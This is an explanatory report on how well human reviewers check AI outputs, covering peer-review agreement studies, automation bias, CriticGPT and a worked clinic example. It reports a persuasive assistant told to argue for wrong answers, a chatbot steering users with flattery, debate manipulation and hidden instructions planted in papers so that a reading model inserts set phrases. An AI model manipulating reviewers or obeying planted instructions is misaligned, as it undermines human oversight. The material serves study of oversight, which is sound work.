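One expert's score for a proposal's training plan predicted a second expert's score for the same plan only slightly better than it predicted the second expert's score for another criterion. Pina and colleagues conclude that the experts formed a general impression and then scored each criterion to match it. If so, the official weights had little effect, because each expert had already combined the criteria in their own way.

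The psychiatrists' scores show that such habits differ between people. The correlation between a reply's empathy and boundaries scores was 0.90 for Rater B, 0.40 for Rater A and 0.05 for Rater C. Rater B seems to have treated the two as nearly the same thing and Rater C as unrelated, but Rater C's boundaries scores varied so little that a low correlation was likely anyway.

Criterion scores may also fail to explain a final decision. *NIH peer review*, a study of grant scores at the US National Institutes of Health, found that only 43% of the reviewers who changed their overall score after a panel discussion also changed a criterion score. The others left no record of which strength or weakness had changed their minds. If reviewers are asked to name a specific fault and its location in the text, a colleague can check it.

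### What discussion changes

Panels often meet to settle their differences, and their scores are closer together afterwards. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* found that reviewers did not agree beyond chance before meeting. An earlier paper from the same research programme, *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017), compared several panels that had discussed the same applications. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports an alpha of 0.08 among individual reviewers, 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. Each panel had reached a fair degree of consensus, but one panel's view of an application did not help predict another's.

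In the 2017 paper, panel members' scores converged more when they spent more time discussing whether a score matched the reviewer's comments. The paper's title quotes one such remark. The correlation was 0.94, but it was based on only a handful of panels. As scores converged within panels, they also diverged more between panels.

*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) cites a study from 2000 in which pairs of reviewers discussed the quality of patients' medical care. Members of a pair agreed more after talking, but they agreed no better with reviewers from other pairs. An organisation that measures agreement after its reviewers confer could therefore conclude that its check had become reliable when the result still depended on which reviewers took part.

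Panels can reach different conclusions from the same written reviews. *Exploring the potential role of community engagement* describes two panels that received identical initial scores and comments on four proposals. The panels raised similar topics but described the strengths and weaknesses differently and made different scoring decisions on all four. One panel included members of the public as well as scientists, so discussion may not explain the whole difference.

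A large panel may also contain fewer independent opinions than it appears to. In NIH meetings every panellist votes, but usually only three have reviewed the application in detail, and they announce their scores first. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019), in *Laughter and the Chair*, report that the other panellists' scores are anchored to those. If the errors of k reviewers correlate at ρ, their average is only as precise as that of this many independent reviewers:

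k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Twenty panellists whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent panellists, so putting 20 into the Spearman-Brown formula would greatly overestimate the panel's reliability.

#### Learning or conformity?

Scores may converge because reviewers learn from one another or because they go along with the group, and it is hard to tell which.

Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019), in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, compared 3,870 reviews from ACL 2018, a language technology conference, before and after reviewers saw the authors' replies and one another's reviews. The scores stayed the same in 87% of reviews, and about as many rose as fell. The best predictor of a change was the gap between a reviewer's score and the other reviewers' scores. On a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1, a model that always guessed "no change" scored 0.30. A model using only features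 of the authors' replies scored 0.34, one using only the reviewers' scores scored 0.53, and one using both scored 0.54.

Gao and colleagues interpret this as conformity and suggest hiding reviewers' reviews from each other, so that they change their scores only in response to the authors. But reviewers whose scores are far from the rest are also more likely to have made a mistake, and they saw their colleagues' arguments along with the scores. They may have changed their scores because they noticed a mistake or found an argument convincing, and the data can't distinguish this from conformity.

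Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, found that reviewers at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 also moved their scores towards one another's. Average disagreement fell by 9 to 10% overall, by 41 to 48% for papers chosen for talks, and by under 7% for most rejected papers. Part of that difference probably arises because a paper is more likely to be chosen if its doubters raise their scores. Many reviewers changed their scores within an hour of the reviews' release, when authors had had little time to reply, which suggests that the reviewers were reacting to one another. The study had no comparison group of reviewers who couldn't see the other reviews.

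The ICLR 2020 data that Huang analysed may show the same convergence. For 24% of papers, all the reviewers gave the same final score, whereas a model that ignored their influence on one another predicted 19%.

#### Who speaks first

People often worry that the first speaker sways the whole group. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues tested this at ICML 2020, another machine learning conference, with 1,544 papers on which reviewers disagreed. The organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the online discussion for a random half of the papers, and the least favourable reviewer to open it for the rest. Many reviewers complied. The reviewers who opened the discussions had given average scores of 4.0 on a six-point scale in the first group and 2.8 in the second.

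If reviewers followed the first speaker, papers whose discussion opened favourably should have been accepted more often. The conference accepted 21% of those papers and 25% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 points lower to 1 point higher, so any advantage from a favourable opening was probably tiny. Reviewers' scores still moved closer together, by about the same amount in both groups. The trial is good evidence against herding towards the first speaker, but it provides little evidence either way on whether reviewers conform to the group's average.

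These reviewers had written their own assessments and could read everyone else's before the discussion began. The result may not apply to a meeting where people see a draft for the first time and a senior colleague speaks right away.

#### When a meeting is worth the time

Discussion often changes reviewers' scores very little. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) found that the authors' replies and the discussion together moved scores by less than 0.1 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the European programme, experts scored proposals at home and then travelled to Brussels to agree on a final score. The final score had a correlation of 0.96 with the average of their original scores. It differed from that average by 10 points or more, out of 100, for only 1.5% of proposals, and it was about as likely to be lower as higher.

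Small changes can still matter near a cut-off. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves 10 to 13% of proposals across the funding line. These figures don't show whether the changes were improvements, because nobody knows which proposals deserved funding.

Pina and colleagues suggest using the plain average for most proposals and holding meetings for the roughly 15% on which experts differ widely. The same approach would suit a final check on model outputs, but someone would also have to test a sample of the outputs that all the reviewers approved. If they all approve a faulty output, there is no disagreement to trigger a meeting.

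When reviewers disagree about a fact, they can check the source together. If one reviewer flags a dose and two don't, they should settle it by checking the prescription. The organisation can log whether reviewers withdrew a flag because they had checked the source or because the others were unconvinced. If it plants known errors in the queue, it can also compare the flags on them before and after discussion. If reviewers often drop correct flags, the discussion is lowering the catch rate, even if everyone agrees at the end.

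## Giving reviewers help from AI

If reviewers miss too many errors, an organisation can give them AI software that looks for errors or suggests a verdict. The software will sometimes be wrong, and automation bias makes reviewers less likely to notice. Research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s described operators who followed an automated recommendation even though their own judgement was correct. A test of AI help therefore has to separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

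### What help did to the model's mistakes

Shi and colleagues ran such a test in July and August 2026. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. Raters judged, for example, whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which statements about a culture were true. Three raters answered each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

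Some raters worked unaided. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason, in random order and without the model's confidence. A third group worked through smaller questions that Gemini 3 Flash had written to break up the task. Gemini filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the others blank.

The committees were right on 62.5% of items unaided, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. Help seems to have made little difference overall, but a larger effect appears when the items are divided by whether the model had answered correctly on its own. The table converts the published rates into counts per 1,000 items.

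| Help | Model alone | Items | Unaided committee right | Helped committee right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | Right | 634 | 492 | 565 |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | Wrong | 366 | 132 | 80 |

With AI help, the committees' accuracy fell on items that the model got wrong, from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini. On items that the model got right, it rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini. Sonnet's help gained the committees 48 correct answers and lost them 56, so their average accuracy hardly changed.

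For a final check, the losses matter more than the gains. The organisation already has the model's answer, so a reviewer adds value only on the items the model got wrong, and on those items the committees lost about two fifths of their correct answers.

Reviewers' overall accuracy can improve even as they become less accurate on the items the model gets wrong. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and Sonnet's help has the same effects as in this study. Overall accuracy would rise by about 6 points, because following the model gives the right answer on nearly all items. But reviewers would be right on only 21% of the model's mistakes, down from 37%.

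Hiding Sonnet's ranking did not protect the raters from its mistakes. When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception, and 16% when choosing between two chatbot replies. With the ranking hidden, Sonnet's written reasons probably misled them. In one case, a trading agent told its manager that it had considered an insider tip. All three unaided raters correctly judged the message not deceptive. All three raters who saw candidate answers called it deceptive, although none was more than 50% confident.

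Breaking a task into steps can have the same effect. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers to the smaller steps, so raters mostly read what it had written. In another example, raters chose between two replies to a user worried about streaming. Gemini's pre-filled answers favoured the reply that the original user had not preferred, and all three raters chose it, while the unaided raters all chose the other reply. The helped raters took between one and six minutes and the unaided raters took under a minute and a half, so time spent would have been a misleading measure of care.

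### How far the result reaches

Shi and colleagues chose items that are hard for models, and excluded datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more. They call their comparisons observational because their records don't show that they assigned raters to conditions at random. Each kind of help came from a different model, so the study can't show whether candidate answers are worse than smaller questions.

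The models' right and wrong answers also came from separate runs, not from the advice that raters saw. This matters most for the factual questions, where candidate answers cut accuracy by 26.3 points. The models could search the web when answering those questions alone but not when advising raters, and some unaided raters may have searched too. On questions about when to treat groups of people differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

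Unaided raters often answered a question without seeing a model answer, so the 36.7% figure doesn't measure how often someone checking a draft catches errors. A clinician reviewing an AI-written letter sees the model's version first, which is closer to the helped condition. This suggests that some of this loss may already occur in ordinary review.

The researchers also describe a mistake that other organisations could easily make. Because of older data, the unaided committees had about seven answers per factual question, while the helped committees had about three. The extra answers made unaided raters look better than they were, so the researchers removed the old data. Comparisons of reviewers with and without help should use committees of the same size.

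### What people still add

Unaided committees and Sonnet had similar accuracy, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but made different mistakes. The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have reached 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

Pairing Sonnet with a second model would have worked less well than pairing it with a person. Sonnet's mistakes overlapped more with Gemini's (0.60) than people's mistakes did with models' (0.41), on a scale where 0 means that two sources' mistakes are unrelated and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same items. Unaided people also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though Gemini was more accurate overall.

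However, the 78% overstates what people know, because some of their useful answers must have been lucky guesses, which no realistic method could tell from knowledge. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss would correct a model's error half the time. If every item had been yes-or-no, a perfect chooser between Sonnet's answers and coin tosses would have reached about 83%.

In practice, choosing between the two sources gained almost nothing. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below using the better source alone. The rules relied mainly on confidence, which is a weak guide. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time.

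A model's confidence is least useful for deciding which outputs to review when human review is most needed. On dangerous household tasks, there were 39 cases in which Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts while the committee was right. A rule that trusted consistent answers kept Sonnet's wrong answer in these cases. An organisation that sends only low-confidence outputs to reviewers would release mistakes like these unchecked.

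A known pattern in the model's errors may be a better signal of when to take people's answers over the model's. When people and Sonnet disagreed on the cultural questions and Sonnet had marked several statements as true, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. When Sonnet had marked exactly one, it was right 133 times and people 20 times. Taking the people's answer whenever Sonnet marked several would have raised Sonnet's accuracy by about 6 points. But the researchers noticed the pattern afterwards, and it arose partly because 93% of the test's questions had exactly one true statement.

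### Help that points to a fault

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried a different kind of help at OpenAI. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to quote lines of code and comment on what was wrong with them. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs. Other contractors, who typically had five years' experience with the programming language, then reviewed programs, spending about fifty minutes on each. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

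Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit, delete or add to them. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, their reviews were more complete than those of unaided contractors but no more complete than CriticGPT's, and they contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they mainly removed false alarms. If CriticGPT had missed a bug, the contractor usually missed it too.

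CriticGPT also looked for problems in answers that an earlier contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported one, contractors who read the critique substantially downgraded the answer 24% of the time. Second contractors working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favor because the 24% covers only answers where it had reported a problem. A contractor might also downgrade an answer because of a false criticism.

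CriticGPT and the models it reviewed are now several generations old, but the form of help still matters. A programmer can test a comment about a particular line by running the code, while a reviewer given a candidate answer with a plausible reason is asked to agree with a conclusion. That may be why critiques helped and candidate answers didn't, although the two studies also differed in their tasks, reviewers and models.

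Newer systems find many errors by themselves. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted something from the paper, so a reviewer who relies on such a tool should look first for what is missing. Litvak did not count false alarms, so we can't tell from this study how many sound passages a reviewer would have to recheck to find those 93 errors.

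People who check an AI reviewer's work miss much of what it gets wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disputed 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. An organisation that adds an AI critic to human review gives its reviewers a second set of outputs to check, and they may be no better at checking those than the original outputs.

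Some designs make the AI's mistakes easier to notice. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people chose which legal provision an online post might violate. Some received a conventional explanation of the AI's choice, while others received "evaluative" help, which presents evidence about the options without recommending one. When the AI was wrong, the odds of a correct choice were about eleven times as high with evaluative help. If 20% of people were right with the conventional explanation, for example, about 73% would be right with evaluative help. The 95% confidence interval runs from four to 28 times, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Participants did worst when the AI's error was a near miss.

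Two other results fit this one. In *ExCritique* (2026), people who used an interactive tool to inspect AI-written explanations found more faulty ones than people who used a simpler tool. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. For a clinic letter, the software could show the prescription next to the dose in the draft and let the clinician compare them.

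### When a person and an AI beat either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from before mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a reviewer does when approving or rejecting a draft. Tasks where people created something showed a small gain that could be due to chance.

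The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same procedure for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

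Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who perform near chance, as with the hotel reviews, can't tell and so overrule it in the wrong cases. If they are right, a review step may lose value as models improve, even if the reviewers' skill doesn't change.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers and almost entirely new experiments, and found the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. The 0.35 figure is based only on the minority of results that included a measurement of the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong.

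An average shortfall doesn't mean an organisation should remove the person. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The finding is still a reason to assign reviewers the checks that software does badly, such as whether a draft leaves out an important symptom, instead of asking them for a second opinion on everything.

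### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

People could in principle learn how far to trust an AI by working with it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with university students, who answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, and on the first four questions it argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one.

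In the third experiment, the model argued against answers that students had got right and were, on average, 95% sure of. The table shows how often students abandoned those answers.

| | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. Almost half of these students abandoned a correct answer for one from an assistant that had misled them four times in a row. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students said that the unreliable assistant was wrong more often, but they still adopted its answer 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the reliable one.

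Feedback also has a drawback. Two thirds of the students whose assistant had always been right followed its advice the first time it was wrong. Reviewers of a good model are in much the same position, since they approve hundreds of sound drafts before they reach the one with the wrong dose.

The students had an unusually hard task because the model, unlike ordinary software, was instructed to persuade them and allowed to make things up. But many reviewers also get little feedback. A clinician who signs a letter rarely hears whether it was right, so months of experience may not teach them how far to trust the software. The conversations were much more persuasive than a bare statement of the supposed answer (42% against 17% overall), so an assistant that argues for its verdict could do more harm than one that only states it.

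Some researchers hope to help reviewers by having two AI models argue opposite sides, so that each exposes the other's mistakes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, they gave one side a rhetorical advantage, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was arguing for the culprit or for an innocent suspect. They used only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may mislead people less. A reviewer who reads two opposing AI arguments still has to check them against the source.

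### When reviewers use AI without saying so

Everything so far assumes the organisation knows which reviewers have AI help. ICML tested that assumption in 2026, when it received 24,661 papers. It banned some reviewers from using language models and let others use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work.

Kim and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the two rules. Among papers whose authors accepted either rule, the conference moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the looser rule. It accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. When reviewers of the same paper had been randomly assigned to different rules, their scores differed by 0.002 points on average. Reviews were somewhat longer under the looser rule.

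Many reviewers ignored the ban. In an anonymous survey, 165 of the 732 respondents who had worked under it (22.5%) said they had used a language model anyway. Of those who had worked under the looser rule, 36.5% reported a use it prohibited. Respondents were volunteers, and the conference excluded reviewers it had already caught, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

Other ways of measuring AI use give very different figures. The conference hid instructions in the papers that told any language model reading them to include two particular phrases in its output. About 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban contained both phrases. An organisation that relied on this method alone would conclude that almost everyone had complied, but it catches only reviewers who give the file to a model that follows the instructions and then copy the phrases into their review. AI-detection software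 classified only 52% of a sample of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, though such software often mistakes a polished human review for an AI-written one.

The trial compared a ban on AI with a looser rule, so the near-identical scores don't show that AI use itself has no effect on a review. For reviewers of the same paper, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from −0.07 to 0.07. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the looser rule and 22.5% under the ban reported using a model. If the rule changed behaviour that much, using AI shifts a score by no more than about 0.1 points on average. But according to the detection software, the rule changed the share of human-written reviews by only 13 percentage points among the randomly assigned reviewers. In that case, AI use could shift a score by half a point in either direction without the trial detecting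 it.

The trial also had no answer key. AI help could have made reviewers better at finding some flaws and worse at finding others while the average score stayed the same, just as the averages in Shi and colleagues' study hid large changes in both directions. Under the looser rule, about 41% of surveyed reviewers used a model to check technical correctness, a use the rule didn't mention. Some may have found mistakes they would otherwise have missed.

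Undeclared use does undermine the assumption that reviewers' opinions are independent. If each reviewer has a 22.5% chance of using AI, independently of the others, 53% of three-person panels will include at least one who does, and 13% will include at least two. Reviewers who consult the same model may miss the same problems. In a very small test described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, four people read the same AI critique of the ICLR paper mentioned earlier and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original referees' scores ranged from 3 to 8. The four may have agreed more closely simply because they had read the same critique.

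The problem is more serious if a reviewer pastes a draft into the model that wrote it. The reviewer then signs off on what is largely the model's check of its own work, and mistakes the model can't recognise are likely to remain. The European exemption from labelling requires a person to examine the substance, and a signature can't show whether anyone did.

A stricter ban might not solve this. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate use often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed, and one said a model may have influenced their final judgement. If an organisation allows a particular tool and records its use, it at least knows which reviews relied on the same tool. A planted-error test remains valid even when some reviewers don't declare their use, because it measures the share of errors caught by whatever mix of person and software did the reading.

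## Setting up a review step and deciding how far to rely on it

An organisation can set up a review step in this order:

1. List the errors that matter and what each would cost.
2. Replace broad ratings with questions that have checkable answers.
3. Have reviewers record their own verdicts before they talk to each other or see an AI's advice.
4. Mix planted errors into the ordinary queue.
5. Set the catch rate that the review has to reach.
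6. Decide in advance what happens if it falls short.

Researchers have tested parts of this sequence but not the whole. The evidence is better for planting errors than for most ways of improving the reviewers.

### Questions with checkable answers

The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments on debts, which it can grant when the debtor doesn't respond. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases that the court had granted. They sorted the errors by whether the court should have refused the judgment, reduced the sum or had the creditor amend the papers. A clinic could similarly separate errors that must stop a letter, such as a wrong dose, from those that a reviewer can fix while reading.

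The researchers then broke the question of whether a request was valid into seven legal requirements, and each requirement into smaller questions. For the date of the last payment, for example, annotators checked whether the complaint gave a date, whether a sworn declaration supported it and whether the creditor had filed within four years of that date. Only 11 of about 8,400 answers were "unclear". Every case met two of the requirements. On the other five, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.77, compared with 0.17 for journal referees.

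The court's papers differ too much from manuscripts for that comparison to show how much the questions helped. Nobody asked the same annotators for a broad rating of the same cases. Narrow questions also don't cover errors that their author didn't think of, so the form should end with a question about whether anything else is wrong.

Reminding reviewers of a checklist may not be enough. Speich and colleagues (2023) ran two randomised trials in which medical journals reminded referees to check important items from reporting guidelines, which list what a paper should tell its readers. The reminders did not measurably improve the published articles. A form that requires an answer to every question is stronger than a reminder, but reviewers can tick boxes without reading, so it needs testing with planted errors too.

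### Deciding before seeing advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

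When the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time. The figure was 8% for those who saw its suggestion immediately and 27% for those who faced one of the three obstacles, so the obstacles prevented a little under half of the drop in accuracy. The three worked about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first. People who trusted the system more also did worse when it was wrong, which is a reason not to choose a design by asking reviewers which one they like.

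Newer tests are less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to diagnose written cases either with an AI system from the start or alone first and then with the AI. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so doctors usually gained by following it. These averages don't separate out the cases where the AI was wrong.

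In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and other tactics to steer them. Warnings during the conversation cut the share of the chatbot's recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Making people write a response to each warning had no detectable extra benefit, although groups of 30 were too small to rule out a modest one.

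de Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tried giving people only part of an AI's explanation, so that they would have to work out the rest. In one of their two studies, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar with the AI's suggestions. Partial explanations made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than no explanation did, but full explanations worked better still.

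Before opening a drafted letter, a clinician could write down the diagnosis, dose and follow-up date, then compare these notes with it. None of these experiments tested that, so a clinic that tries it should measure what share of errors reviewers catch with and without it. Having several reviewers record their verdicts before they talk is easier to justify, because discussion hides what each would have caught alone.

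### Feedback to reviewers

Telling reviewers how their scores compare with other people's seems to do little. In *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 42 reviewers at the Foundation Dam to receive either two personal reports on their scoring or one general report on the committee's. The average gap between two reviewers of the same proposal, on a ten-point scale, fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points with personal reports and from 2.0 to 1.8 with the general one. The personal reports had no detectable advantage over the general one. Since every reviewer received a report, the trial can't show whether the reports helped or reviewers just gained experience.

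The later study of four funders by Hesselberg and colleagues suggests a reason. Habitual strictness accounted for very little of the disagreement, and a report on someone's scoring can't correct much else. The 2021 paper also describes an earlier trial in which reviewers who took a short online course agreed more closely than those who only read instructions (an ICC of 0.89 against 0.61). But they were matching written descriptions to points on a scale, not reviewing real proposals.

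Feedback on missed errors is more promising. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests shown to participants did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). They fixed 28% in the first round, then saw how their solutions had actually performed, and fixed 51% in the second. Practice may explain some or all of the rise, because all participants received this feedback.

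Participants also caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's code had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that alertness fades quickly, but it is still a reason to tell reviewers promptly about each planted error they miss and to keep planting errors after the first test.

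Reviewers can't reliably tell when they need help. In 79% of the tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### Time, fatigue and rare faults

Los Angeles court staff have about four minutes to check a case against more than a dozen requirements, in files averaging 55 pages. An audit by Worledge and colleagues found that 4% of granted cases had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had awards that were too high, and 32% needed amending before judgment. Trained law students took an average of 14 minutes to apply the researchers' questions to a case. Reviewing 30,000 cases a year would take 2,000 hours at four minutes each and 7,000 hours at 14 minutes. An organisation should calculate this time before it promises a careful review of everything. The researchers also found that an AI assistant that cited passages in the file made law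 students about 26% faster and slightly more accurate.

In the programming study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference is the time spent making the fix. The researchers also interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described checking less when they were rushed, when the stakes seemed low and when the AI had been right many times before. Some realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking. Reviewers face similar conditions when the queue is long and the model is usually right.

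People can be much more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare. In a laboratory search task, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a letter differs from searching an image, so the size of the effect may differ too.

No one has established how many drafts a person can check before tiredness affects the result. An organisation can look for a limit by planting errors in drafts and comparing the share that reviewers catch early and late in a shift. It will need a few hundred planted errors to detect anything but a large drop.

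#### When output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company roughly reached that target ten months later. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from 19% to 84%.

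The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. It even fell slightly, which might suggest that the lost human review had not been catching much. But a reversion happens only after several other things have happened:

share reverted = share faulty × chance that someone notices × chance that they undo the change

If faults became twice as common but people were half as likely to notice them, the share of changes reverted would stay the same. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues looked for extra bug fixes soon after AI-written changes and found none, but they couldn't tell whether a fix touched the same files. Other faults, such as code that is hard to maintain, may cause no trouble until after a study ends. The number of reversions per developer rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level, but the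 number of changes rose faster.

The researchers reasonably conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse. The automated reviewers may have caught errors that people no longer looked for. A clinic that judges its letters by the number of complaints can also miss errors, because a patient who doesn't know that a dose is wrong won't complain.

#### Limiting what reviewers receive

An organisation can also control how many outputs go to review. *Pomona* (2026) describes a Bloomberg team that used AI to propose small code improvements. A team member started each one by hand to control how many the team had to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that software projects that accept some changes without review skipped it for 69% of AI-written changes to tests but only 25% of AI-written bug fixes. Openly skipping low-risk items is better than pretending to check everything,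 provided that someone still audits a sample of what was skipped.

### A worked decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. A clinic sends out 500 model-drafted letters a week, and its clinicians spend three minutes checking each, or 25 hours in total. Managers compare 400 drafts with the recordings and find serious errors in 20 (5%), so about 25 faulty drafts arrive each week. They decide that no more than 5 a week should reach patients. The catch rate they need is:

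required catch rate = 1 − (faults tolerated / faults arriving) = 1 − 5/25 = 80%

Over six weeks they plant 60 errors, in the same proportions as the audit found. There are 20 wrong drugs or doses, 20 wrong diagnoses and 20 missing instructions. Before seeing any results, the managers agree on a rule that uses the 95% confidence interval:

- With 55 or more catches, the whole interval is above 80%, and the review passes.
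- With 41 or fewer, the whole interval is below 80%, and it fails.
- With any number in between, they run another round.

The clinicians catch 33 of the 60, so sign-off alone fails. The managers also try two additions on the same letters. In the first, a second clinician reads each letter without seeing the first clinician's verdict, and someone checks the source if either clinician flags the letter. In the second, software compares each letter with the patient's record. The first clinician records a verdict before seeing the software's warnings, then decides whether the warnings are right.

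| | Sign-off alone | With a second reviewer | With an automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug or dose caught | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Wrong diagnosis caught | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Missing instruction caught | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Overall catch rate | 55% | 70% | 87% |
| 95% confidence interval | 42% to 67% | 57% to 80% | 76% to 93% |
| Serious errors sent each week | about 11 | about 8 | about 3 |
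| Extra staff time each week | none | 25 hours | about 2 hours |

The second clinician catches 32 errors when working alone. If the two clinicians missed errors independently, they would catch 79% between them, but they catch only 70% because they tend to overlook the same ones. The software wrongly flags 8% of sound letters, or 38 a week. Dealing with each flag, right or wrong, takes two minutes, which accounts for the two hours.

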